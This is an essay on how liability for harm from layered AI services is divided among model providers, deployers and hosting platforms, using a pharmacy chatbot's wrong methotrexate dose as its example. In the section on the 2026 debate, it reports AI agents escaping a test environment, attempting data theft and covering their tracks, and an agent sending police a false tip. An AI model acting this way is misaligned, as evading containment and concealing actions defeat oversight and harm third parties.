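# Who pays when a layered AI service causes harm: dividing liability among model providers, deployers and hosting platforms

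## How a layered AI service works and how the law divides a loss

A layered AI service is a product that several companies supply together. The model provider, which US bills usually call the developer, trains a general-purpose AI model, which is software that can answer questions, write text or carry out tasks in almost any field. The deployer builds that model into a product for its own customers, such as a banking assistant or a medical chatbot. Often a third company, the hosting platform, runs the model on its computers and sells access to it. When the product injures somebody, each of these companies may have contributed to the failure, and it is rarely obvious which of them should pay.

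This layered arrangement is fairly recent. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) describe how a single organisation used to build a predictive model from start to finish. Outsourcing sped up sharply after 2022, they report, when general-purpose models spared most businesses the cost of training their own. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The roles overlap because a cloud company may also train models and sell finished applications, so the same firm can be the hosting platform for one product and both model provider and deployer for another.

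Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot in its app to answer customers' questions about their medicines. The chain rents the chatbot's model, made by a large model provider, through a cloud platform. A patient with arthritis asks how to take methotrexate, which arthritis patients normally take once a week. The chatbot says to take it once a day. The patient follows the advice, spends weeks in hospital, and has $1,000,000 in medical bills and lost earnings.

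### One request, from the patient to the model and back

The patient sees only a chat window with the pharmacy's logo. They control only how the question is worded and what it leaves out, such as a kidney problem that would change the right dose.

Before the patient's question reaches the model, the pharmacy's software adds standing instructions (answer only questions about medicines, send the customer to a pharmacist when in doubt), passages from the pharmacy's drug database and usually the earlier part of the conversation. Microsoft, which sells services of this kind, calls the text that goes to the model the metaprompt, and treats the software that prepares it as an application layer, separate from the platform underneath. This layer belongs to the deployer, here the pharmacy, and most of the quick changes can be made in it. The pharmacy can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon. It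 can also replace the database, block whole topics, hold an answer back until a pharmacist approves it, or log every conversation and have somebody read the logs. It is the only company in the chain that knows for certain that the person asking is a patient about to take a medicine.

From there the text goes to the hosting platform, which runs the model and returns the result. The platform can also filter inputs and outputs, and Microsoft describes platform-level safety systems that screen both for things like hate speech and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. A general filter would probably let through a polite, confident but wrong answer about methotrexate, because it is neither hate speech nor a jailbreak.

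The platform keeps different amounts of data for different models. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, rents out other companies' models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon stores no traffic for Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. For the newer Claude Fable 5.2, it stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic doesn't receive the conversation in either case. So when a patient sues a year later, the only surviving record may be the pharmacy's own log, if it kept one. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers are responsible for what they and their users enter and for what the model produces, and AWS may suspend customers who break its terms.

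The model provider did most of its work months before the patient asked about methotrexate. It chose the training data, tested the model, and decided which weaknesses to describe in the documentation. It can still release a corrected version or tighten its terms of use. But it may never see the question or learn that a pharmacy uses its model for dosage advice.

Other arrangements divide these roles differently. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes systems that a company builds in-house, systems that call another company's model, and systems that a supplier builds or fine-tunes to order. If the pharmacy had bought access directly from the model provider, the provider would also have hosted the model, and the patient's words would have passed through the provider's computers.

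Responsibility is even harder to trace when a deployer fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on the deployer's own examples. Suppose the pharmacy fine-tunes the model on thousands of answers that its pharmacists wrote in the past. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup, because nobody can easily separate what each contributor put in. They also note that control is spread over several organisations and shifts over time. If the provider updates its model, a product that worked on the old version may break, and the deployer may be unable to undo the change. A chatbot that the pharmacy tested thoroughly in March could therefore give wrong doses in June.

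No company in such a chain sees all of it. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), developers know the limits and failure modes of their models but not how customers will use them, while deployers, often smaller and less technically capable, adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs. A supplier may not warn others of a risk because it keeps the information confidential or has not noticed the risk. The hardest case is a risk that exists only when components are combined. Suppose the pharmacy's database uses "qw", prescribers' shorthand for once a week, the model turns this into "daily", and the patient ends up in hospital. The database is correct, and the model handles the same question well when the text spells out "weekly".

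Companies have tried to divide these duties among themselves. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, is based on the principle that every component should have exactly one accountable party. In its worked example, an attacker tricks a customer-service chatbot into exposing personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the trick and for documenting it, the platform for keeping its customers' systems isolated from one another, the application developer for input checks and access controls, and the organisation that deploys the chatbot for deciding which data it could reach. Without such a division, CoSAI expects the provider to blame the configuration, the platform to blame its customer, and the application team to blame the limits of the model.

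That advice is sensible for deciding who repairs what. It helps less in the methotrexate case, where every component could pass its own inspection. The framework also assigns security work, leaving open who compensates the patient.

### What the patient has to prove

The patient cannot sue the chatbot because, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes, an AI system is not a legal person. The patient must instead trace the harm to a human being or a company that can be held liable. There are two main routes.

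Negligence is liability for harm that somebody causes by failing to take reasonable care. In American law the patient generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the injury would not have happened without the breach, that the link between the two is close enough (which depends heavily on foreseeability), and that there was real damage. The pharmacy might be negligent because it launched the chatbot without testing its answers on dosage, the model provider because it knew that the model mixed up dosing schedules and did not warn anyone, and the platform because it kept serving a version that the provider had withdrawn.

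The standard of reasonable care depends partly on how a court classifies the chatbot. If it is a service, the law firm Epstein Becker Green expects courts to apply the standard of the relevant profession. For dosage advice, that would presumably mean asking what a competent pharmacist would have said. That standard would be demanding for the pharmacy and a poor fit for a cloud company.

Under strict product liability, the patient must show that the product was defective in its design, manufacture or warnings and that the defect caused the injury, but need not show that anyone was careless. The pharmacy's chatbot might be defective because it does not check doses against the database before answering.

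It is unsettled whether this route is open in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) reports that many courts have historically reserved product liability for tangible things and treated software as a service or as a vehicle for ideas. Some newer decisions go the other way. The most relevant to layered services is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit in a Florida federal trial court over a chatbot's conversations with an underage user. The judge allowed product claims about the chatbot's design, such as its alleged lack of age checks, but dismissed those based on what the chatbot expressed. The judge also allowed claims against Google as a component supplier, meaning a company whose part goes into another company's product, because the chatbot allegedly ran on Google's model.

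In the pharmacy case, that ruling's reasoning about components would let the patient bring a claim against the model provider. The other half of the ruling is a problem for the patient, because the chatbot expressed the wrong dose in words. The patient's lawyers would have to argue that the injury resulted from a missing safety check, and the court might not agree. *Garcia* is also weak authority, because it was an early ruling on whether the case could go ahead, and the parties settled. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

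The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. According to the law firm K&L Gates (2026), it also covers companies that substantially modify an AI system. A substantial modification is a change large enough to shift responsibility to whoever made the change, so a pharmacy that heavily fine-tunes a model would want to know whether its changes qualify. The rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*.

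### Collecting the money and bearing the loss

Arguments about AI liability often confuse whom the patient can collect from with which company bears the loss after all claims between the companies are resolved. These can be entirely different companies. A rule that makes one company pay the patient may cost it nothing in the end if it can recover the full amount from the others.

Suppose a court finds the pharmacy 60 percent at fault, the model provider 30 percent and the platform 10 percent. Under joint and several liability, the patient can demand the full $1,000,000 from any one of them, including the platform. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the patient must collect $600,000, $300,000 and $100,000 separately and bears the loss of any share that goes unpaid. In a more extreme example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim with a $100,000 loss is 1 percent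 at fault, a poor defendant 98 percent and a rich defendant 1 percent. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect $99,000 from the rich defendant.

American states use different rules. *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026), by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, counts seven states that apply pure joint and several liability and 14 that apply pure several liability. The other 29 use a mixture, in which a defendant owes the whole sum only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, commonly 50 or 51 percent.

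After the patient is compensated, the companies can divide the loss among themselves in two ways. The first is contribution, the right of a party that paid more than its share to recover the excess from the others. If the patient collects the full $1 million from the model provider, the provider can claim $600,000 from the pharmacy and $100,000 from the platform. EU law calls this recourse. According to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, a company that has compensated the victim can pursue the other liable companies under national law.

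Indemnity shifts the entire loss instead of sharing it. The law sometimes imposes it. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer give the example of a manufacturer that must cover an innocent retailer for a defective product. A contract can also impose it. If the pharmacy promised in its cloud agreement to cover any claim over its chatbot, it bears the whole $1,000,000, regardless of the 30 percent and 10 percent shares the court assigned. Nguyen and colleagues expect the provider and the deployer, as corporations with lawyers, to settle most of this by agreement, before or after any harm occurs. Legislatures seldom intervene. Colorado's 2026 law divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault, but only in discrimination claims over automated decisions, so it would not apply to a wrong dose.

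As long as every company can pay, the choice between joint liability and several liability makes little difference to who bears the loss, though it determines who has to collect from whom. The two rules divide the loss differently when one company is judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too thinly insured to pay what a court awards. In the table, the pharmacy has only $200,000.

| Situation | Patient bears | Pharmacy bears | Model provider bears | Platform bears |
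|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay, with contribution | $0 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Everyone can pay, but the pharmacy promised indemnity | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Pharmacy has $200,000; several liability | $400,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Pharmacy has $200,000; joint and several liability, and the patient collects from the provider | $0 | $200,000 | $700,000 | $100,000 |
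| Pharmacy has $200,000; joint and several liability only from 50 percent fault | $400,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |

The last row approximates the mixed rule that most states use. The pharmacy is over the threshold and owes the whole loss, but it doesn't have the money. The provider and the platform are under the threshold and owe only their shares, so the patient recovers the same amount as under several liability. The mixed rule helps a victim only when the company with most of the fault can also pay. That will often not be the case if Reed and colleagues are right that deployers tend to be the smaller firms in the chain.

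Contribution is not always available. Alabama holds each defendant liable for the full amount and generally refuses contribution between wrongdoers, unless they have a valid indemnity agreement or the one that paid was wholly without fault. The patient's choice of whom to sue there can permanently decide who bears the loss. In most states that allow contribution, the time limit for claiming it runs from the payment to the victim rather than from the injury, so the provider and the pharmacy could still be arguing over the methotrexate loss years after the patient has been paid.

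### Where insurance comes in

Most companies pay such sums through liability insurers. A primary policy pays first, and an excess policy pays once the primary policy is used up. If the pharmacy owes the whole $1,000,000 and has a $500,000 primary policy with a larger excess policy above it, each insurer pays $500,000.

Working out which insurer pays is harder when two policies at the same level could apply. Insurers write clauses for this situation. A pro rata clause limits the insurer to a proportion of the loss, an excess clause makes its policy pay only after the others, and an escape clause releases the insurer altogether if other cover exists. According to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, how insurers split a loss depends mainly on the wording of these clauses, and fault does not affect it. If the pharmacy had bought a general liability policy and a special AI policy, and both contained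 escape clauses, each insurer could refuse to pay because the other policy existed.

An insurer that has paid a loss can demand a direct share from another insurer only if both cover the same risk for the same insured. The pharmacy's insurer and the model provider's insurer cover different companies, so the pharmacy's insurer cannot demand a direct share after paying the patient. It has to take over whatever claim for contribution or indemnity the pharmacy had against the provider, which lawyers call subrogation. If the pharmacy gave up that claim in its contract, the insurer has no claim to bring. The division of the loss among the insurers therefore follows the division among the companies, including any part set by a cloud provider's click-through terms.

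### Why ride-hailing is a useful comparison

There is no long record of AI claims yet, but ride-hailing posed a similar problem a decade earlier. A company such as Uber or Lyft ran the platform, an independent driver supplied and drove the car, and each had its own insurer. After a crash, each party had some reason to say that another should bear the loss, until legislatures wrote the division into law. There is therefore evidence from before the rules, after them, and when a state later changed them. The comparison is imperfect, partly because a pharmacy chain that deploys AI is bigger and better advised than a driver. More seriously, a ride-hailing app records the minute a ride begins, but no log shows how much of a wrong answer came from the model and how much from the instructions around it.

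The comparison still provides three tests for any proposed division of an AI loss. The first is whether it leaves a coverage gap, a loss that no party's insurance pays because each insurer leaves it to another. For example, the pharmacy's insurer might exclude AI-generated advice while the provider's insurer covers only the provider's own carelessness. The patient's compensation would then depend on the pharmacy's own funds.

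Double coverage is the opposite problem. The pharmacy, the model provider and the hosting platform might each buy $1,000,000 of coverage for the same wrong dose. The pharmacy's customers would pay for all three policies through higher prices, although the patient can collect only once. The overlap may still be worth having in case one policy fails.

The remaining test is incentives, meaning whether the company that finally bears the loss could have prevented it at reasonable expense, and whether having to pay makes it more careful. The test applies after the companies have settled their claims against each other, because a provider that pays the patient $1,000,000 and then recovers it all from the pharmacy has little new reason to fix its model.

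## The case for making the model provider answer first

One reason to make the model provider answer first is that it knows more about the model than the other companies do. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that only the developer decides how to design and test a model, what to train it on and which safeguards to build in, and that these decisions determine whether the model does harm. The pharmacy in the methotrexate case made none of these decisions. It could ask the model a few hundred questions about medicines before launch, but it could not see the provider's test results on dosing schedules or the text from which the model had learned them.

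The provider can also fix a flaw once for everybody. Suppose 500 businesses use the same model, and each would have to spend $20,000 to discover that the model sometimes turns a weekly dose into a daily one. Together they would spend $10 million to find the same flaw. The provider might find and correct it for $1 million, which would improve every product built on the model. But downstream checks are cheaper if only 20 of the 500 businesses answer questions about medicines and each can block the error with a $5,000 database check, for a total of $100,000. The argument is therefore strongest for flaws that cause harm in many products, and weaker for flaws that matter in only a few.

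The largest model providers can also easily pay a $1,000,000 judgment, while a deployer may be a start-up with little insurance. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot in *Garcia*, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Google, which allegedly supplied the model, can still pay. Not every provider has such resources, since some models come from small laboratories.

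Supporters, including the Future of Life Institute, also worry that a patient who has to prove carelessness or a defect needs evidence about training and testing that the provider keeps to itself. For catastrophic harm, the institute proposes strict liability without proof of a defect. A milder remedy is to keep the defect requirement and let courts infer the defect from the circumstances.

The argument from knowledge has a weakness, though. As the AWS arrangement showed, a provider may never see its customers' conversations, so the pharmacy would learn of a run of wrong doses long before the provider did. The relevant knowledge would be split between them unless the provider required its customers to report such errors, which it would have good reason to do if it expected to pay.

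### How the AI LEAD Act puts the developer first

US Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, turned this reasoning into a bill, the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937). They introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee. It is not law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, Durbin argued that letting victims sue would force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind. According to a one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill prescribes no particular safety steps and leaves companies to find their own.

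The bill would treat any AI system as a product, settling nationwide a question that American courts have left open. Much of the rest is conventional, and the law firm Leake Andersson, in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, traces part of it to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators.

Section 101 makes a developer liable if the claimant proves any one of four things by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely true than not). In each case the claimant must also show that the failure was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count.

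| Ground in section 101 | What the patient must prove | How it might look in the methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer did not take reasonable care over the design, and normally also that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk | The provider skipped tests on dosing schedules, and a known training method would have cured the confusion |
| Careless warnings | The developer gave inadequate instructions or warnings about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen | The provider knew that the model mixed up "weekly" and "daily" and left this out of its documentation |
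| Broken warranty | The developer made a definite promise about the product, and the product did not live up to it | The provider advertised the model as accurate on medication questions |
| Dangerous defect | The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, in a foreseeable use or misuse | The model got the schedule wrong often enough for a court to call it unreasonably dangerous |

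The definition of "design" covers the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product, so a provider could not defend itself by saying that nobody designed the model to misread "qw". The patient may also ask the court to infer a defect without identifying a specific one, if the accident was a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of something else.

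Only the last ground is strict liability, which makes the developer liable even if it took all possible care and never had a contract with the patient. But the patient still has to show a defect, and the bill does not define one. Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith writing on a blog for companies that defend product cases, asks what a "defective condition" would mean in software, and doubts that anyone can yet say what "ordinarily" happens with a large model whose answers depend on its training, guardrails, setting and prompt. It is unclear whether a model that gives the right methotrexate schedule 999 times out of 1,000 would be defective under this wording. The patient must prove a reasonable alternative design on the careless design ground but not on the strict one. Read literally, the bill could therefore make strict liability easier to prove than careless design.

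Lanphear also objects to the breadth of the harms the bill covers, which include reputational injury and "distortion of a person's behavior", and thinks the bill unlikely to pass in its current form. Lawyers on the other side have an interest too, since members of the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' association, would bring the suits. The association thanked the sponsors in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*.

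Under Section 102, a deployer is liable as if it were a developer only if it makes a substantial modification to the product, or if it intentionally misuses the product, contrary to its intended use, and the misuse causes the harm. A use that the developer intended counts as neither substantial modification nor misuse. If the developer named no intended use, the court infers one from the market the developer targeted and how it distributed the product.

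Section 302 sets the order in which the companies pay. If the developer is in the case, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay any likely judgment, and the deployer has not modified or misused the product, the court must dismiss the deployer on request. If the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise cannot be held to account, the court may hold the deployer liable for everything the developer would have owed. The deployer can then seek indemnity from the developer, including its legal fees.

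The pharmacy drops out of the case if the provider is a large American company. If the provider is a bankrupt start-up, the pharmacy may have to pay the patient $1,000,000 for a model it did not train. Its claim for indemnity would be nearly worthless, because the rule makes the pharmacy liable in the provider's place precisely when the provider cannot pay or cannot be found. Foreign providers are a partial exception, because Title IV of the bill would require them to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. An agent is easier to find than an overseas office, but appointing one does not provide any assets to pay the patient.

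Even before any accident, the stand-in rule gives a pharmacy good reason to check that its model provider is solvent and insured, because the pharmacy could be held liable in the provider's place. The pharmacy might also pay more for a model from a provider that is both.

### Testing the text

Suppose the pharmacy buys a finished chatbot and ignores three months of complaints about wrong doses. Because it has not modified the product and is using it as the seller intended, section 102 does not apply to the pharmacy. If the developer can pay, section 302 requires the court to dismiss the pharmacy. So a deployer that was merely careless appears to escape liability under the Act, though it had the best chance of stopping the harm.

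The patient could probably still sue the pharmacy for ordinary negligence under state law, because Section 304 overrides state law only where it conflicts with the Act, and the dismissal rule applies only to suits under the Act. The pharmacy might argue that such a suit conflicts with the federal rule that releases deployers, and the bill leaves that question to the courts.

A pharmacy that builds its own chatbot on a rented model is in a different position. The US Senate's text defines an AI system broadly enough to include applications, and a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" one. The pharmacy wrote the instructions, connected the database and put its name on the result, so on a literal reading it is the chatbot's developer, while the model provider is the developer of the model inside it. Both would then face all four grounds in section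 101. Section 302 refers to "the developer" in the singular and does not explain which of the two must be solvent before a deployer can leave the case.

The definitions therefore create an odd incentive, because a pharmacy that builds its own product and checks it with some care takes on a developer's liability, while one that buys a product off the shelf without checking it does not. The bill softens this slightly by not counting a change that only reduces risk as a substantial modification, but that exception does not help a company that coded the application itself.

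The definition of "deployer" is just as broad. It includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes or operates one for others to use. A cloud platform that runs the model seems to qualify, and so does a person typing questions at home. Read literally, section 302 lets a court ask either to stand in for an insolvent developer. Because the section uses the word "may", judges can refuse, and most presumably would for the person at home.

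Section 302(c), which covers cases where both companies contributed to the harm, is the hardest passage to make sense of. Under it, each company may be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". But paying only for one's own portion is several liability, the opposite rule. Suppose the provider is 40 percent responsible for the $1,000,000 loss, and the pharmacy, which substantially modified the model, is 60 percent responsible but has only $200,000. Under the usual joint and several rule, the patient collects $200,000 from the pharmacy and $800,000 from the provider. If each company owes only its own portion, the provider pays $400,000 and the patient is left $400,000 short.

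A court could still apply the usual rule by reasoning that one overdose led to one hospital stay, that each company's conduct caused all of it, and that each "portion" is therefore the whole. The sponsors may have wanted that result. The section-by-section summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* describes the two as jointly and severally liable and leaves out the words about portions. But the bill lets a deployer that paid for the developer's conduct recover the money and gives the developer no matching claim, which is easier to understand if the drafters expected the developer never to pay more than its share. This is a serious gap in a bill meant to make liability predictable, and a single sentence could close it.

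The confusion may outlast S. 2937, because a draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 has closely similar rules, as described in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* from the legal news service Mondaq. Developers would face negligence, warranty and strict liability claims. Deployers that modify or misuse a product would be treated as developers, and developers and deployers would be jointly and severally liable where both contributed to the harm.

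### The debate in autumn 2026

In 2026 the argument in Washington shifted from chatbots to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In the best-known incident, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. People call it the Hugging Face incident, after its victim, a company that hosts AI models.

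The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is hard to apply when AI agents break into systems without an employee telling them to. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks a company can claim ignorance only once, because after several incidents it knows what its agents can do.

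Hawley responded with a second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, this time with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Hawley's office announced it on 1 October 2026, according to the Targeted News Service, and Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the two senators had introduced it. The bill would amend the hacking law to cover operators and developers of AI agents. According to 葉, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. Both would face criminal as well as civil liability.

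A developer can therefore be liable for what it should have known, while an operator can be liable only for what it actually knew. That leans toward putting the provider first, but the rule requires fault and covers only hacking, so the methotrexate patient would get nothing from it. It is also tougher on developers than what Hawley had outlined days before. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he proposed liability for reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users, and told a Senate hearing on 30 September that when an AI product causes serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible."

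Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at the same hearing to adopt strict liability for developers. A week later, on 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a proposal in that direction, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. The Targeted News Service calls it a discussion draft, meaning that she published it for comment before introducing it. It would make developers responsible for harm by their agents even if they took reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). One such third party would be someone whose computer an agent attacked. Whether the act would help a pharmacy's customer may depend on whether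 a chatbot that only answers questions counts as an agent.

The Trump administration also talks about making AI companies pay, but as an alternative to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that he and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better. On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify a penalty.

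Existing law does not clearly make the creators liable. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in Stanciuc's article that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and no one would be liable. Bessent's principle would hold only if something like the AI LEAD Act became law.

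Other lawmakers prefer to have officials check safety in advance. Senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks on the same day as Trahan's draft. Such a duty might prevent some injuries, but it would not by itself compensate anyone.

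The incidents behind all this activity are a poor guide to layered services. OpenAI was running its own agents when they attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic was running its own agent when it sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. In each case the provider was also the deployer, so there was nobody else to share liability. Almost everyone can agree that the maker should pay in such a case, but that agreement doesn't extend to cases where a pharmacy has built its own product on another company's model.

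### Objections and replies

Part of the disagreement is over what "strict liability" means. Kahn compares it to the rule for tiger owners, who pay for any harm the animal does, however careful they were. The AI LEAD Act uses the weaker product version, which requires a defect. Many objections apply more strongly to the tiger rule, and many of the benefits supporters promise depend on it. For example, The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would move risk from society to the companies that stand to profit, but a product rule does this only for harms that a claimant can tie to a defect.

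Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. The provider of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and change. The provider cannot recall the copies, monitor their use or send everyone a correction, so the argument that one fix protects every product largely fails. 葉 notes that users can remove the safety restrictions, and that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defence and transparency.

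One reply is that release is the last chance to influence an open-weight model, so it matters more that the provider tests it properly beforehand. The AI LEAD Act partly follows this logic by judging defects as of the time of distribution. The Act also excuses a developer from strict liability if a substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm, but not if the developer could reasonably have anticipated the change, and everyone in the industry expects some users to remove safeguards. Open-weight providers therefore have reason to worry, as do American deployers that pick a model from an overseas laboratory, since they may have to answer in court in that laboratory's place.

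Kahn also expects that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A provider that pays for every wrong dose will want to approve the pharmacy's instructions, read its logs and set its rules, and may eventually find it simpler to sell a medicines chatbot itself. It could raise prices instead, but it can't match them to risk unless it knows what each customer is doing. Suppose one dosage answer in a million leads to a $1,000,000 injury, so the expected cost is $1 per dosage answer. If one question in a thousand is about dosage and the provider can't tell which, it will add a tenth of a cent to every question. The pharmacy then pays a tenth of a cent for an answer with an expected cost of a dollar, and other customers, such as schools and travel agents, cover the difference.

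Supporters can answer that a provider with money at stake would learn to tell them apart, as insurers do, and that a patient is better off with one solvent company responsible than with a chain of firms blaming each other. Both answers are plausible, though the second would mean less competition in exchange for safety, which small deployers would dislike.

The misuse objection is that the provider would pay for other people's decisions. A kitchen-knife maker does not compensate stabbing victims, and a model provider might ask why it should compensate a fraudster's victims. The AI LEAD Act partly accepts this objection. A person who intentionally misuses the product is liable as a developer, but the original developer also remains strictly liable for a defect that is dangerous under reasonably foreseeable misuse. So the provider would pay for the fraud only if the model was defective in allowing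 it. The provider may well pay most of the judgment in that case, because the fraudster has usually spent the money or disappeared.

A provider can also use its terms of service to bring its customers into the case. If the terms forbid medical advice, the pharmacy's chatbot looks like intentional misuse, and the pharmacy loses its right to dismissal. This would not release the provider, because a pharmacy using a general-purpose model to answer questions about medicines is among the most foreseeable kinds of misuse.

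Liability could also make providers secretive. *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), by the policy group ARI, contrasts suing companies with granting them immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure, and notes that immunity would in principle encourage them to be fully open about their practices. A provider that expects its own test results to appear in court may run fewer tests or write less down, and the pharmacy would then know even less about the model's trouble with weekly doses. Under the Act, the duty to warn covers risks that the developer should have foreseen as well as those it knew about, so refusing to look for them is no defence. This helps, but proving what a company would have found if it had looked is expensive.

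Several Republicans on Hawley's own subcommittee worried more broadly that new rules would slow the United States in its competition with China. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa told the hearing that the country must not fall behind. The AI LEAD Act would at least bind foreign developers that sell in the American market on the same terms, which its registration rule is meant to make possible. It could do little about a Chinese company with no American assets, and a deployer using that company's model would be left to pay.

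The strongest objection to the provider-first view comes from the pharmacy example. The provider might spend $1 million and still leave some dosing errors in a general-purpose model, while the pharmacy could have checked every dose against a database it already owned. If the provider pays and the court dismisses the pharmacy, the pharmacy has much less reason to make that check. Supporters can fairly reply that the pharmacy still risks its reputation and liability under state law. They could also add a duty of reasonable care for deployers to the bill, which would keep the provider first in line without releasing a careless pharmacy from the case.

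## The case for making the deployer answer first

The pharmacy could have checked the methotrexate answer against a drug database and, if the patient collected the tablets there, against its own dispensing records, which also contained the correct schedule. No model provider or cloud company has those records, and people who want the deployer to answer first base their case on differences like this.

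The pharmacy also chose to offer a dosage chatbot. It had rented a general-purpose model and could have limited it to questions about opening hours and deliveries. Instead, it let the chatbot discuss doses to save money on pharmacists' time, and that decision created most of the danger.

A deployer such as a pharmacy can match its spending on precautions to the risk more precisely than a provider can, because it knows which questions concern doses. If the pharmacy expects to pay $1 in injury costs per dosage answer, it has reason to add a database lookup that costs a fraction of a cent. If too many errors still get through, it can return dosage questions to its pharmacists.

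The patient dealt only with the pharmacy, trusted its name and probably has no idea whose model wrote the answer. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If a pharmacist had given the wrong dose over the phone, few people would doubt that the pharmacy should pay. By Schneier's reasoning, excusing the pharmacy because software gave the answer would reward companies for replacing staff with a cheaper system that also frees them from liability for mistakes.

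### The rule for suppliers of parts

American product law already has a rule that points in this direction: section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which covers components. The Restatement is a 1997 summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement binds nobody until a court adopts it. Tennessee's highest court adopted section 5 in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). A Texas appeal court quoted it in *Toshiba International Corporation v. Shannon Henry and Teresa Henry*, noting that the state's supreme court had cited the Restatement favourably.

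A company that sells a sound part generally does not answer for what somebody else builds with it. As the law firm Thompson Coe explains in *Component Suppliers*, section 5 makes the seller liable in two situations:

- The part was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The seller substantially took part in fitting the part into the design of the finished product, this made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

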